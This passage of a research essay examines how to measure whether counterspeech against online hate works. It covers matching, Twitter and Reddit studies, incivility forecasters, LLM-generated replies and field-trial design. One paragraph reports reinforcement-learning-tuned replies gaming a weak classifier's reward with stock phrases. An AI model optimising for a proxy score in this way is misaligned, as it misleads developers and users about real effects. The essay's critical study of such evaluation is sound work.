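| Mild posts | 160 of 800 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Vicious posts | 120 of 200 (60%) | 480 of 800 (60%) |
| All posts | 280 of 1,000 (28%) | 520 of 1,000 (52%) |

Politeness has no effect on anyone here, but the bottom row suggests that it prevents hate in 24 cases out of 100. Collecting more data would not help, because the gap would still be 24 points with a million replies, and the small margin of error would make the apparent effect more convincing.

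One remedy is matching, in which the researcher pairs each polite reply with an angry reply to a similar post and compares outcomes only within the pairs. In the example, the researcher would compare 20 per cent with 20 per cent and 60 per cent with 60 per cent, so the false effect disappears.

Matching works only if the researcher can tell mild posts from vicious ones. In a large collection a classifier has to do this, and classifiers make mistakes. Suppose it labels 80 per cent of each kind correctly. Among posts labelled mild, 22 per cent of authors post hate again after a polite reply and 40 per cent after an angry one. Among posts labelled vicious, the figures are 40 and 58 per cent. Politeness still seems to help by about 18 points, so matching on the classifier's labels has removed only about a quarter of the bias. Matching also can't directly balance unrecorded factors, such as whether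 the two people already knew each other.

### Plain opinions on German Twitter

In *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions*, the most thorough study of this kind, Lasser, Herderich and colleagues (2025) used matching to reanalyse the German discussions. After exclusions, the corrected count was 130,127 discussions, with 1,150,469 tweets from 130,548 users.

To find out which strategies people used, the team first read 1,000 tweets and developed a list of categories from them. Annotators with training in psychology then labelled 15,692 tweets. The final categories were:

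- opinion: a view, not necessarily an objective one, without insults;
- constructive comment: information, an honest question, a warning of consequences, a correction of somebody's behaviour or wording, or the exposure of a contradiction;
- sarcasm, including irony and cynicism;
- insult, whether of a person, a group or an institution;
- other, including tweets that nobody could interpret.

The team trained a classifier on these labels and used it to label the remaining tweets. The task was hard even for people. According to the 2023 preprint of *Collective moderation*, two annotators chose the same strategy for only 1,279 of the 2,259 training tweets they had both labelled. The team began training on those agreed cases, a technique that Herderich, Lasser and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Measuring complex constructs in large-scale text with computational social mixed methods*. They also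 tested the classifier only on tweets where at least three of four annotators agreed. When an opinion tweet from this clearer set was compared with another tweet, the classifier gave the opinion tweet the higher opinion score 84 per cent of the time. It was probably less reliable on tweets that were harder to label.

The researchers looked for effects at three levels. The smallest was an exchange in which one user tweeted, a second replied and the first tweeted again. They matched replies that used a strategy with replies that didn't. The first tweets in matched exchanges had similar scores for hate, toxicity, emotion and strategy, and came from users who were similarly active and attracted similar numbers of replies. The researchers then adjusted for the remaining differences. For most strategies, the matched groups differed by less than 0.1 standard deviations on each characteristic. The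 match was worst for opinions, the strategy that had the best results, but the differences were still below 0.2.

For whole discussions and for days, they used a method from economics that treats hate as a series of measurements over time:

hate now = constant + trend + effects of earlier hate + effects of present and earlier strategies + error

Including earlier hate matters because hateful discussions tend to stay hateful. The researchers fitted this model to successive tweets in 3,569 discussions of at least 50 tweets, and then to daily averages for 1,461 days.

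Plain opinions had the best results at every level. A user who received one was less likely to post a hateful or toxic tweet next. The effect was small, but only about 20 per cent of tweets in the collection were hateful to begin with. Opinions were also associated with less hate, toxicity and extreme speech within discussions and across days. Sarcasm had similar associations within discussions, especially when many participants sounded like members of the two organised groups. Constructive comments were associated with less toxicity but more extreme speech.

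### What the study can say about facts

These results raise doubts about the usual text criteria. CONAN's experts relied on facts more than on any other strategy, and the experts who rated replies for CSEval judged specific, logical arguments to be more coherent. A reply consisting only of "I think that's unfair" would do badly by both standards. If Lasser and colleagues are right, such a reply, which almost anybody can write, may do more good than a carefully sourced rebuttal.

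The study doesn't establish this, however, because it examined replies to political tweets in general, not only to hateful ones, and the people replying didn't have to be objecting to anything. One of the team's examples of an acceptable opinion is a polite complaint to the journalist Anne Will about how she moderated a discussion. A reply that agreed with a hateful tweet in milder words could also count as an opinion. The finding is therefore more about the tone of political argument than about the choice between two pieces of counterspeech.

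The constructive category also combines facts with honest questions, warnings and accusations of hypocrisy, which Benesch and her collaborators treated as separate strategies with different risks. "Extreme speech" increased after constructive comments, but the measure counts resemblance to either organised group, so some of the increase could come from people who sounded more like Reconquista Internet, whose purpose was to oppose hate. The preprint concluded that constructive comments reduced both hate and toxicity, while the published article mentions only toxicity.

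Part of the advantage for opinions may come from how the categories are defined. The daily analysis calculates average strategy use and average hate from the same day's tweets. Opinions by definition contain no insults, so days with more opinions tend to have fewer insults, and insults are defined in a way that is close to hate speech. The researchers left insults out of their models because insults overlapped too much with hostile statements about other groups. Including those statements should remove some of the built-in link between opinions and lower hate, but probably not all of it.

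The analysis of pairs of tweets avoids that problem, but it includes only people who tweeted again. If a certain kind of reply drives the angriest authors out of the discussion, those who remain will look calmer even though nobody has changed. A charity that wants to shut down abuse might count driving an author away as success, but this analysis leaves those cases out.

Confounding may also remain, because the listed characteristics used for matching describe the first tweet, its author and the discussion, but not the person who replied. For example, someone who replies with a mild opinion may usually get on with the first tweet's author. The researchers allowed for errors in classifying the reply by recalculating their results many times with simulated mistakes. That makes the margins of error more realistic, but it doesn't correct for a classifier that misjudged how vicious the first tweet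 was.

Mentions of the speaker's own group or another group tended to go with more hate, even when they were inclusive. But in randomised trials, messages that asked people posting hate to consider the group under attack sometimes reduced it. People are more likely to mention a group when the argument is already about that group. Such arguments may well be more hateful from the start, so the randomised evidence deserves more weight here. Lasser and colleagues could not test empathy because they found too few examples in more than a million tweets.

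### Forecasting the rest of the conversation

Records of real conversations also include what came after each reply, so researchers can train a model to predict what will follow a new reply and use that prediction to score the reply. The score is still an intrinsic measure, because the model's only input is text, but the model is trained on outcomes instead of experts' wording.

Yu, Blanco and Hong (2023) did this in *Hate Cannot Drive out Hate*. They collected 34,115 replies to hateful comments in 39 Reddit communities and gave each reply a score for the incivility of the conversation that followed:

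incivility = 0.8 × U − 0.2 × C

U is the sum, over everyone in the conversation, of the square root of the number of uncivil comments that person wrote. C is the same sum for civil comments. Because of the square root, several comments from one person count less than the same number from different people. For example, four uncivil comments from one person add 1.6 to the score, while one each from four people add 3.2.

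The measure matched people's judgements well. Two annotators read 240 pairs of conversations and agreed on which was more uncivil in 194 of them, and the score ranked the same conversation as more uncivil in 183 of those. A reply that draws one civil comment scores −0.2, which counts as better than the 0 for a reply that ends the exchange. That ranking is debatable, because someone trying to stop an argument might prefer silence.

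The researchers divided the scores into high (the top quarter), medium and low (the bottom quarter), then trained a language model called RoBERTa to predict the level. The table gives the average F1 over the three levels, weighted by their size.

| What the model used | F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing: it always predicted "medium" | 0.32 |
| The hateful comment alone | 0.42 |
| The reply alone | 0.44 |
| Both | 0.46 |
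| Both, after training on a related task | 0.52 |

The second row is the most informative, because it shows that a model that wasn't given the reply predicted the outcome almost as well as one that was. Much of what can be predicted about a conversation can therefore be predicted before anyone replies, as in the invented example. The reply alone may also predict the outcome well partly because it reveals what kind of comment it was answering.

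Even the best model identified only 23 per cent of the replies that preceded low incivility. It did better at separating the 5 per cent of replies with the best outcomes from the 5 per cent with the worst, with an F1 of 0.75. Choosing between two reasonable drafts is much harder than separating these extremes.

Replies that preceded more incivility tended to be longer and contain more negative words, more uses of "you" and more quotations from the hateful comment. These quotations would raise a relevance score based on overlap with that comment. It is unknown whether the quotations cause harm, and Yu and colleagues make no causal claims about them.

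Later work hasn't clearly improved the forecasts. Yu, Arnold and colleagues (2024) revised the score in *Measuring and Forecasting Conversation Incivility* to include several kinds of hostile and friendly behaviour. Their best model reached 0.51, while GPT-4o, which they prompted without further training, reached at most 0.42. In their data, 92 per cent of the "medium" cases were replies that nobody had answered, so the model was largely predicting whether a conversation would continue.

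Song, Perez and colleagues (2025) reported a much higher figure in *Echoes of Discord*. They studied what hateful commenters on Reddit did after receiving counterspeech, using 5,723 pairs of comments and replies. The commenter stayed away in 33 per cent of cases, returned with more hate in 20 per cent, and returned with something that wasn't hateful in 47 per cent. Their best model predicted these three reactions with an F1 of 0.77. The same model reached 0.73 from the hateful comment alone, so here too the reply added little to the prediction.

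The 0.77 may be too high. In a separate test, the same type of model correctly identified 87 per cent of the authors who stayed away. When Song and colleagues combined their best models into a two-stage predictor, it identified only 26 per cent of them. The published figures suggest that some models were tested on equal numbers of each reaction, while the combined predictor was tested on the real mixture. If the team evened out the numbers by copying rare examples before dividing the data, some copies would have appeared in both the training and test sets. A version of Llama 3 that the team trained for the task scored only 0.46.

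### Writing replies for a predicted outcome

Hong, Blanco and colleagues (2024) took the next step in *Outcome-Constrained Large Language Models for Countering Hate Speech*. They trained one classifier to predict incivility and another to predict whether the author would return without hate, then used them to steer Meta's small model Llama 2 7B. They compared four methods:

- Prompting: the request for counterspeech names the outcome they want.
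- Selection: the model writes five or ten drafts, and a classifier picks the one with the best prediction.
- Fine-tuning: the model learns from real replies that preceded the desired outcome, or from an existing dataset such as CONAN.
- Reinforcement learning: the model writes a reply, and a classifier awards two points for the best predicted outcome, one for the middle and none for the worst. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

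The researchers thought posting the replies would be difficult and arguably unethical, so they graded them with the same classifiers. Two graduate assistants also judged 50 replies from each of three methods.

| How the replies were produced | Predicted civil conversation | Predicted non-hateful return | Judged effective by raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 23% | 18% | not rated |
| Request for a civil outcome | 54% | 49% | not rated |
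| The same request, best of ten drafts | 86% | 55% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on replies that preceded civility | 18% | 35% | not rated |
| Fine-tuning on CONAN | 23% | 48% | 80% |
| Reinforcement learning for civility | 77% | 71% | 72% |
| Crowd workers' replies | 27% | 37% | not rated |

The 86 per cent figure is very weak evidence, because the same classifier chose the drafts and scored them. Even a classifier that labelled 23 per cent of drafts civil at random would find at least one civil draft among ten for 93 per cent of posts (1 − 0.77¹⁰).

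This classifier was only slightly better than random. Its F1 was 0.46, against 0.32 for always predicting "medium". On real conversations, its predictions of low incivility were right 32 per cent of the time, when roughly a quarter of all replies belonged in that group. Hong and colleagues argue that such classifiers can still reliably tell which of two replies will have the better outcome, and cite F1 scores of 0.66 to 0.75. But those scores come from the earlier test on extremes, which also compared replies to different comments, so the model could use the comments to help predict the outcome. Ten drafts written for one post all respond to the same comment, so the model can distinguish them only by the replies, which are less informative.

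The raters ranked the three methods in the opposite order from the civility classifier. Three methods could easily fall in that order by chance, but the gap between 54 and 80 per cent is large for samples of 50. The two assistants also initially agreed on only 64 per cent of their judgements of effectiveness. The format of the drafts may explain the reversal. The assistants found only half of the selected drafts suitable for posting, because many were essays, letters or scripts for several speakers. One reply to an insulting comment about a transgender woman began with a title and an introduction. The classifier had learned from ordinary Reddit comments, which seldom take these forms, so its high scores for such text mean little.

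Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because it optimises for whatever the classifier rewards. In one version, the researchers fine-tuned the model on crowd workers' replies, then trained it to write replies that would bring hateful commenters back to the conversation without hate. Its replies scored highest on an automatic measure of grammar, repetition and focus, and the classifier predicted a non-hateful return for 57 per cent of them. But they had almost no variety. Over the whole test set, the model used only 12 words that the crowd workers hadn't, which suggests it was repeating a few stock phrases.

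A more accurate classifier would not solve the problem of confounding. Suppose a developer trained one on the 2,000 invented conversations, using only the replies. It would correctly predict less hate after polite replies, 28 per cent against 52, and would stay correct as long as people kept choosing their tone in the same way. A model that used those predictions to write replies would change that pattern by being polite to everyone. People who write vicious posts would still post hate again 60 per cent of the time, but the classifier would predict 28 per cent.

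## What field measures miss, and how to test a text score

Field trials avoid confounding by assigning replies at random. They usually measure whether the author deletes the hateful post and how much hate they post afterwards. Both measures have faults that random assignment doesn't remove.

### What a deletion means

A trial records that an author deleted a post after a reply, but not why. The author may feel regret, embarrassment or fear of an employer, or may plan to post it again elsewhere. Bär and colleagues checked with X that the author, and not the platform, had removed the post, but that doesn't show the author's reasons. Gennaro and colleagues leave open whether their messages changed private attitudes or only made people less willing to be hostile in public.

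The reason for a deletion may matter less to the group under attack, since the post is gone either way. Deletion therefore shows fairly well whether a post stays up, but it is a poor measure of persuasion. Even for visibility, it leaves out timing. Bär's team checked for deletion after two weeks and Gennaro's after four, so a post that vanished within an hour counted the same as one that stayed up for ten days and had probably reached most of its audience. Researchers could separate some of these cases with little extra work by recording when each post disappeared and searching the author's later posts for a near copy.

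### How a classifier can hide an effect or fake one

Later hate is harder to measure, because users post far too much for researchers to read and a classifier has to do the counting. If it detects a share *s* of hateful posts and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless ones, then:

posts counted as hateful = *s* × hateful posts + *f* × harmless posts

In an invented example, each user sends 200 posts a month, and the classifier wrongly flags 2 per cent of the harmless ones.

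| Group | Hateful posts per user | Share detected | Posts counted as hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 10 | 80% | 11.8 |
| Reply that reduces hate | 9 | 80% | 11.0 |
| Reply that prompts coded language | 10 | 70% | 10.8 |

The reply in the middle row cuts hateful posts by 10 per cent, but the count falls by only 6.6 per cent. The classifier misses part of the reduction and adds nearly four false alarms per user to both groups. Equal error rates therefore shrink an effect and add noise, so a trial needs more users to detect it, but they seldom create an effect from nothing. (They can do so if a reply makes people post less of everything, because false alarms then fall too.)

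The reply in the bottom row doesn't reduce hate. It leads some authors to swap slurs for code words that the classifier doesn't recognise, so the count falls by 8.5 per cent. In this trial, it would look better than the reply that worked.

A shift to coded language is plausible, since two of the five charities in the focus groups run by Dinkar and colleagues said that abusers often use "algospeak", wording chosen to escape moderation systems. Gennaro and colleagues counted a later tweet as xenophobic only if it contained a term from their list and Perspective gave it at least a 50 per cent probability of severe toxicity. An author who switched to a term outside the list would have appeared to improve. Munger's count of a single slur has the same weakness. The bias could also differ between strategies, since a warning about employers gives people more reason to disguise their hate than an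 appeal to empathy does. Bär and colleagues used a classifier to count hateful posts in their experiment, and only generic warnings significantly reduced the count. There is no evidence that people who received these warnings turned to coded language, but the published outcomes can't rule it out.

Vocabulary also changes over time, whether or not anyone replies. *The Role of AI in Counterspeech* (Obermaier, Buerger and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of researchers and practitioners, gives the example of *Lügenpresse* ("lying press"), a German term that a classifier trained on older data might miss. Such changes affect all groups within one trial alike, but they are a bigger problem when comparing trials run years apart.

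Researchers can correct for unequal errors by having people label a random sample of later posts from each group, without knowing which group a post came from. Prediction-powered inference, one of several methods that Herderich and colleagues review, uses the labels like this:

corrected average = classifier's average + average of (human label − classifier's label) in the sample

In the example, the labels would show that the classifier overcounts by 1.8 posts per user in the group without a reply and by 0.8 in the group that turned to coded language. After correction, both groups have 10 hateful posts, and the false effect disappears. The sample must be large because hateful posts are rare. The labellers must also know the code words, which members of the attacked group may recognise best. Herderich and colleagues report that researchers almost never correct for classifier errors in their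 statistical analyses.

### People who disappear from the data

A follow-up of two or four weeks is too short to show whether a change lasts or people just happened to post less for a couple of weeks. Longer follow-up is possible. Jahani and colleagues measured posting for four months after their 20-week video campaign ended. But more accounts close or become private over a longer period, and the people who leave may not be typical.

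Twitter suspended about 10 per cent of the users whom Gennaro and colleagues enrolled, presumably including some of the most hateful. If the replies didn't affect who was suspended, the groups remain comparable, but the results describe only people who kept their accounts. But the share of users lost for any reason was 4.1 percentage points lower among those who received messages about a minority member's experience than among those who received no reply (p = 0.029). That difference was one of several tested and may be due to chance. If it was real, the messages prevented some suspensions, and the analysis may have understated their benefit because more heavy offenders stayed in that group.

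Users who stop posting create a similar problem. Gennaro and colleagues could not calculate the xenophobic share of later tweets for 46 users who posted nothing afterwards, so that measure excludes them. If a reply drove a user off the platform, the measure would not record it.

*Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) observes that most research on effectiveness uses the author's level of hate speech as its main outcome. The study examines whether new members of online hate communities stop posting there after they encounter counterspeech. Leaving could matter more than avoiding a slur, though a person who leaves one forum may join another. Both outcomes still concern people who write hate speech, and none of the field trials of replies described here asked members of the attacked group how they felt.

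### What practitioners count as success

For *Counterspeakers' Perspectives* (2024), Mun, Buerger and colleagues interviewed ten activists who had been answering hate online for between two and ten years. The activists found it rewarding when a comment section improved, when one person changed their mind, and when a reader who had been upset by the comments felt better after seeing a reply. A trial might detect the first two results if it measured bystanders as well as the people posting hate, but to detect the third it would have to ask the upset reader.

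Many of the activists also considered counterspeech a moral duty. On this view, a reply can be right even if it changes nobody, and no trial could disprove that. But a duty to speak up is a weak reason to have a machine write the reply, and participants worried about authenticity and losing their agency.

Mun and colleagues also surveyed 342 social media users. Of the 330 who had seen hate speech online, 73 per cent said they had stayed silent at some point because they didn't think a reply would have an impact, and 31 per cent because they feared angry or threatening messages. Good evidence that replies have an effect might therefore persuade more people to take part. Given the fear of abuse, trials should also record what happens to the people who reply, because a drafting tool that saves volunteers time may not help them overall if it also exposes them to threats.

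The charities that Dinkar and colleagues consulted judged success differently depending on the kind of abuse. Two of them described cases in smaller communities and ethnic minority groups in which the abuser knows the target and tries to isolate them by spreading lies or private images. The damage may be done by the time the abuser deletes the post, so a better sign of success would be that friends and neighbours stand by the target, or that the target finds legal advice or a helpline. Dinkar and colleagues also discuss dogpiling, in which many accounts attack one person at once, and suggest that the number of replies may then matter more than their quality. If a text score rates each reply separately, a plain message of support is rated no higher for being the twentieth, although the target may value it highly.

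Researchers could test effects on targets by recruiting people who regularly receive abuse, such as local politicians, with their consent. A team would answer the hateful posts sent to them only in randomly chosen weeks. Participants would report each week how afraid, supported or willing to post they felt. They would know which weeks brought replies, so the trial could not separate the effect of the words from the effect of knowing that somebody was helping. The combined effect may be what matters to a charity.

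For the Council of Europe's *Study on the effectiveness, risks and potentials* (2025), six civil society organisations in five EU countries completed a written evaluation and tracked their campaigns with a tool that had more than 130 data inputs. Such records can show which posts attracted attention and what staff learned, but an organisation also needs a comparison group to show what would have happened without a campaign.

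### Testing whether a score predicts effects

To show that a text score can reliably stand in for real-world effects, researchers would need to test many systems in the field, check whether the score predicts the size of each system's effect, and then repeat the trial on a new platform with a different audience. One successful trial of a high-scoring system would not be enough, because a low-scoring system might have worked just as well.

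The figures below are invented. They give the true effect of six systems on deletion, in percentage points compared with no reply.

| System | Text score (0 to 100) | Effect on platform 1 | Effect on platform 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| B | 65 | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| C | 70 | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| D | 75 | +2.5 | +1.5 |
| E | 80 | +2.0 | +0.5 |
| F | 85 | +3.5 | +1.0 |

On platform 1, the correlation between score and effect is 0.89. Ten more points on the score go with about one more deletion per 100 replies, so a developer could use the score to make a reasonable guess about a seventh system. On platform 2, the correlation is −0.23. Replying still helps there, by one percentage point on average, but the score doesn't indicate which system to use. A developer who relied on the platform 1 trial would choose F, which on platform 2 does no better than A and does worse than B.

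A real trial can only estimate these effects. With about 530 users per system, as in the experiment by Bär and colleagues, chance would typically move each system's measured deletion rate by about 1.1 points. The systems' true deletion rates differ by about the same amount, so the correlation of 0.89 would typically shrink to around 0.6. With 5,000 users per system, it would be about 0.85.

The number of systems matters as well. With only two, the correlation is always 1 or −1 unless their scores or effects are equal, because a straight line fits any two points. With more systems, the correlation must reach these values to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level:

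| Number of systems | Correlation needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.997 |
| 4 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.44 |

Most field trials have compared only two to four kinds of message, and even the trial on anti-Shia slurs compared only five. These trials were designed to test whether particular messages work, and they include too few messages to validate a score. Even six systems are barely enough, because if the correlation across them were 0.89 and the measured effects had no error, the plausible range for the correlation across systems in general would still run from about 0.3 to 0.99.

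Combining past trials would provide more messages, but the trials also differ in platform, year, sender and outcome, any of which could explain why one message did better than another. There also aren't many trials to combine. *Online interventions for reducing hate speech and cyberhate* (Windisch, Wiedlitzka and colleagues, 2022) described such interventions as having only recently emerged.

Researchers need a separate test to learn whether a score helps choose among one system's drafts. A model could write several drafts for each post, and researchers could randomly assign each post to get either the highest-scoring draft or one picked at random. Any difference in outcomes beyond chance would come from using the score. The test needs only two groups, but they would have to be very large, because the benefit of choosing one decent draft over another is probably small.

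A validation trial should include a system trained to raise the score, because such training may inflate the score without helping anyone. Each audience also needs its own test, since a score that predicts whether authors delete their posts may not predict whether targets feel comforted.

### From screening to a field trial

Nobody can run a field trial on every draft, so it makes sense to start with cheap tests that expose few people to the replies, and to keep only the replies that do well for further testing.

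**Screening for safety and accuracy.** Automatic scores can catch obvious failures, but factual claims need a separate check against reliable sources, because the most persuasive reply may not be the most accurate. Obermaier and colleagues describe political persuasion experiments with more than 79,000 people, in which about a third of the checkable claims by the most persuasive model were false. A developer who selected replies only for their effect could therefore spread misinformation. At this stage, replies should only pass or fail, because the score hasn't been shown to reliably rank those that pass.

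**Ratings in context.** Raters should see the conversation, the date of the post, how far it has spread, the size of the author's following and the audience the reply is meant for. The raters should include experienced counterspeakers and members of the attacked group. Developers should also include one or two safe but poorly rated systems in the next stages of testing, because they can't learn whether ratings predict effects if they test only the top-rated ones.

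**An experiment on readers.** Participants see the same hateful exchange with the new reply, a neutral reply or no reply. Bystanders and members of the attacked group answer different questions, and researchers analyse the two groups separately. If a reply makes targets feel worse, this is the best stage to find out, because participants have consented and the researchers can offer support.

In a preregistered field trial, researchers publish their plan before seeing the results, then randomly assign users to receive a reply from the new system, a generic message or no reply. Including a no-reply group lets them test whether answering helps at all, and the generic-message group lets them test whether the system does better than a few fixed sentences that cost almost nothing. Without the generic-message group, a developer could credit the model with an effect that any reply would have had.

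Preregistration alone doesn't prevent ambiguous results. Bär and colleagues preregistered their experiment, but its 18 comparisons still produced no clear winner. The plan should specify one main outcome for one audience, the size of each group, and how the analysis will treat suspended and silent accounts.

| Stage | What a good result supports | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | The reply is safe and accurate enough to show to raters | Whether anyone would find it useful |
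| Ratings in context | Informed people think it suits the situation | Whether they are right |
| Experiment on readers | It changes what attentive people think, feel or intend | Whether users would notice it, and what they would do |
| Field trial | It changes the measured behaviour of these users on this platform at this time | Its effect elsewhere, on private attitudes, or in much larger numbers |

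The last item in the table matters especially for machine-written replies. A trial usually sends each user one reply, while a deployed system could answer every hateful post on a platform. Obermaier and colleagues warn that so many automated messages could drown out genuine conversation or provoke a backlash. To test this, a platform would have to randomly assign whole communities to receive many or few machine-written replies.

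### Access, consent and review

Outside researchers depend on platforms for data. Bär and colleagues could not have run their trial without X's programming interface. Obermaier and colleagues call for strict enforcement of Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives researchers rights to platform data. Even full data access would not let researchers assign communities to different treatments or learn how the ranking system had handled a reply. Platforms could do both, though they might not want to publish an unfavourable result.

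Consent is a harder problem. *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* argues that users agree to receive public replies when they accept X's terms of service. They do, but that doesn't mean they agree to let researchers assign the replies at random, invent the people who send them and analyse a month of posts. The team even posted remarks about a breathtaking sunset to make its accounts look natural. A university ethics board approved the study, and there is a reasonable case for it, since the replies were mild, the posts were public and asking permission first would have left only volunteers. That case is weaker for long conversations or for replies meant to shame someone.

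Bystanders and targets haven't consented either, and a reply may bring a hateful post more attention. Researchers could reduce the deception by labelling the account as a bot. Dinkar and colleagues consulted charities, and the participants from one of them, a group of young survivors of gender-based violence, unanimously wanted machine-written replies labelled. A trial with labels would also test the version such a charity might be willing to use.

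Debriefing, which means telling people afterwards that they were in a study, conflicts with long follow-up because users may behave differently once they know that researchers have been watching their posts. A team that wants to observe six months of ordinary behaviour must therefore wait until the end to debrief people.

Human review of posts and replies protects users but limits the size of a trial. Six systems with 5,000 users each would produce 30,000 replies, and checking them at one a minute would take 500 hours, much of it spent reading abuse. The results would also apply to a model with a human checker, not to the model alone. When a checker rejects a reply, the user should stay in the assigned group and receive a replacement or nothing, to avoid the imbalance that affected the trial with Polish tweets.

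### Are field trials too slow?

Developers can object that a field trial is out of date by the time it is published. Bär and colleagues tested Llama 3 on a single platform in the summer of 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced it. A text score can be computed in seconds for any model and any platform.

The objection is right that no research team could run a trial for each new model, and a small charity may never be able to run one. But a validation trial mainly tests whether a score predicts effects, and that relationship may hold for later models too. If it held for a range of systems on two platforms, developers could use the score on new systems with some confidence and repeat the trial occasionally to check that it still held. The score's speed would then be an advantage. So far, the score has not been shown to predict effects on any platform.

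The trials are also faster than the objection implies. Bär and colleagues recruited their users in seven weeks and followed each one for two weeks. A charity or platform that already uses a system could collect evidence continuously by leaving a small random share of hateful posts unanswered and sending a generic message to another small share. It would have to exempt threats and other urgent cases. The organisation could then test each new model in the same ongoing trial, and would find out within months if its replies had stopped helping.
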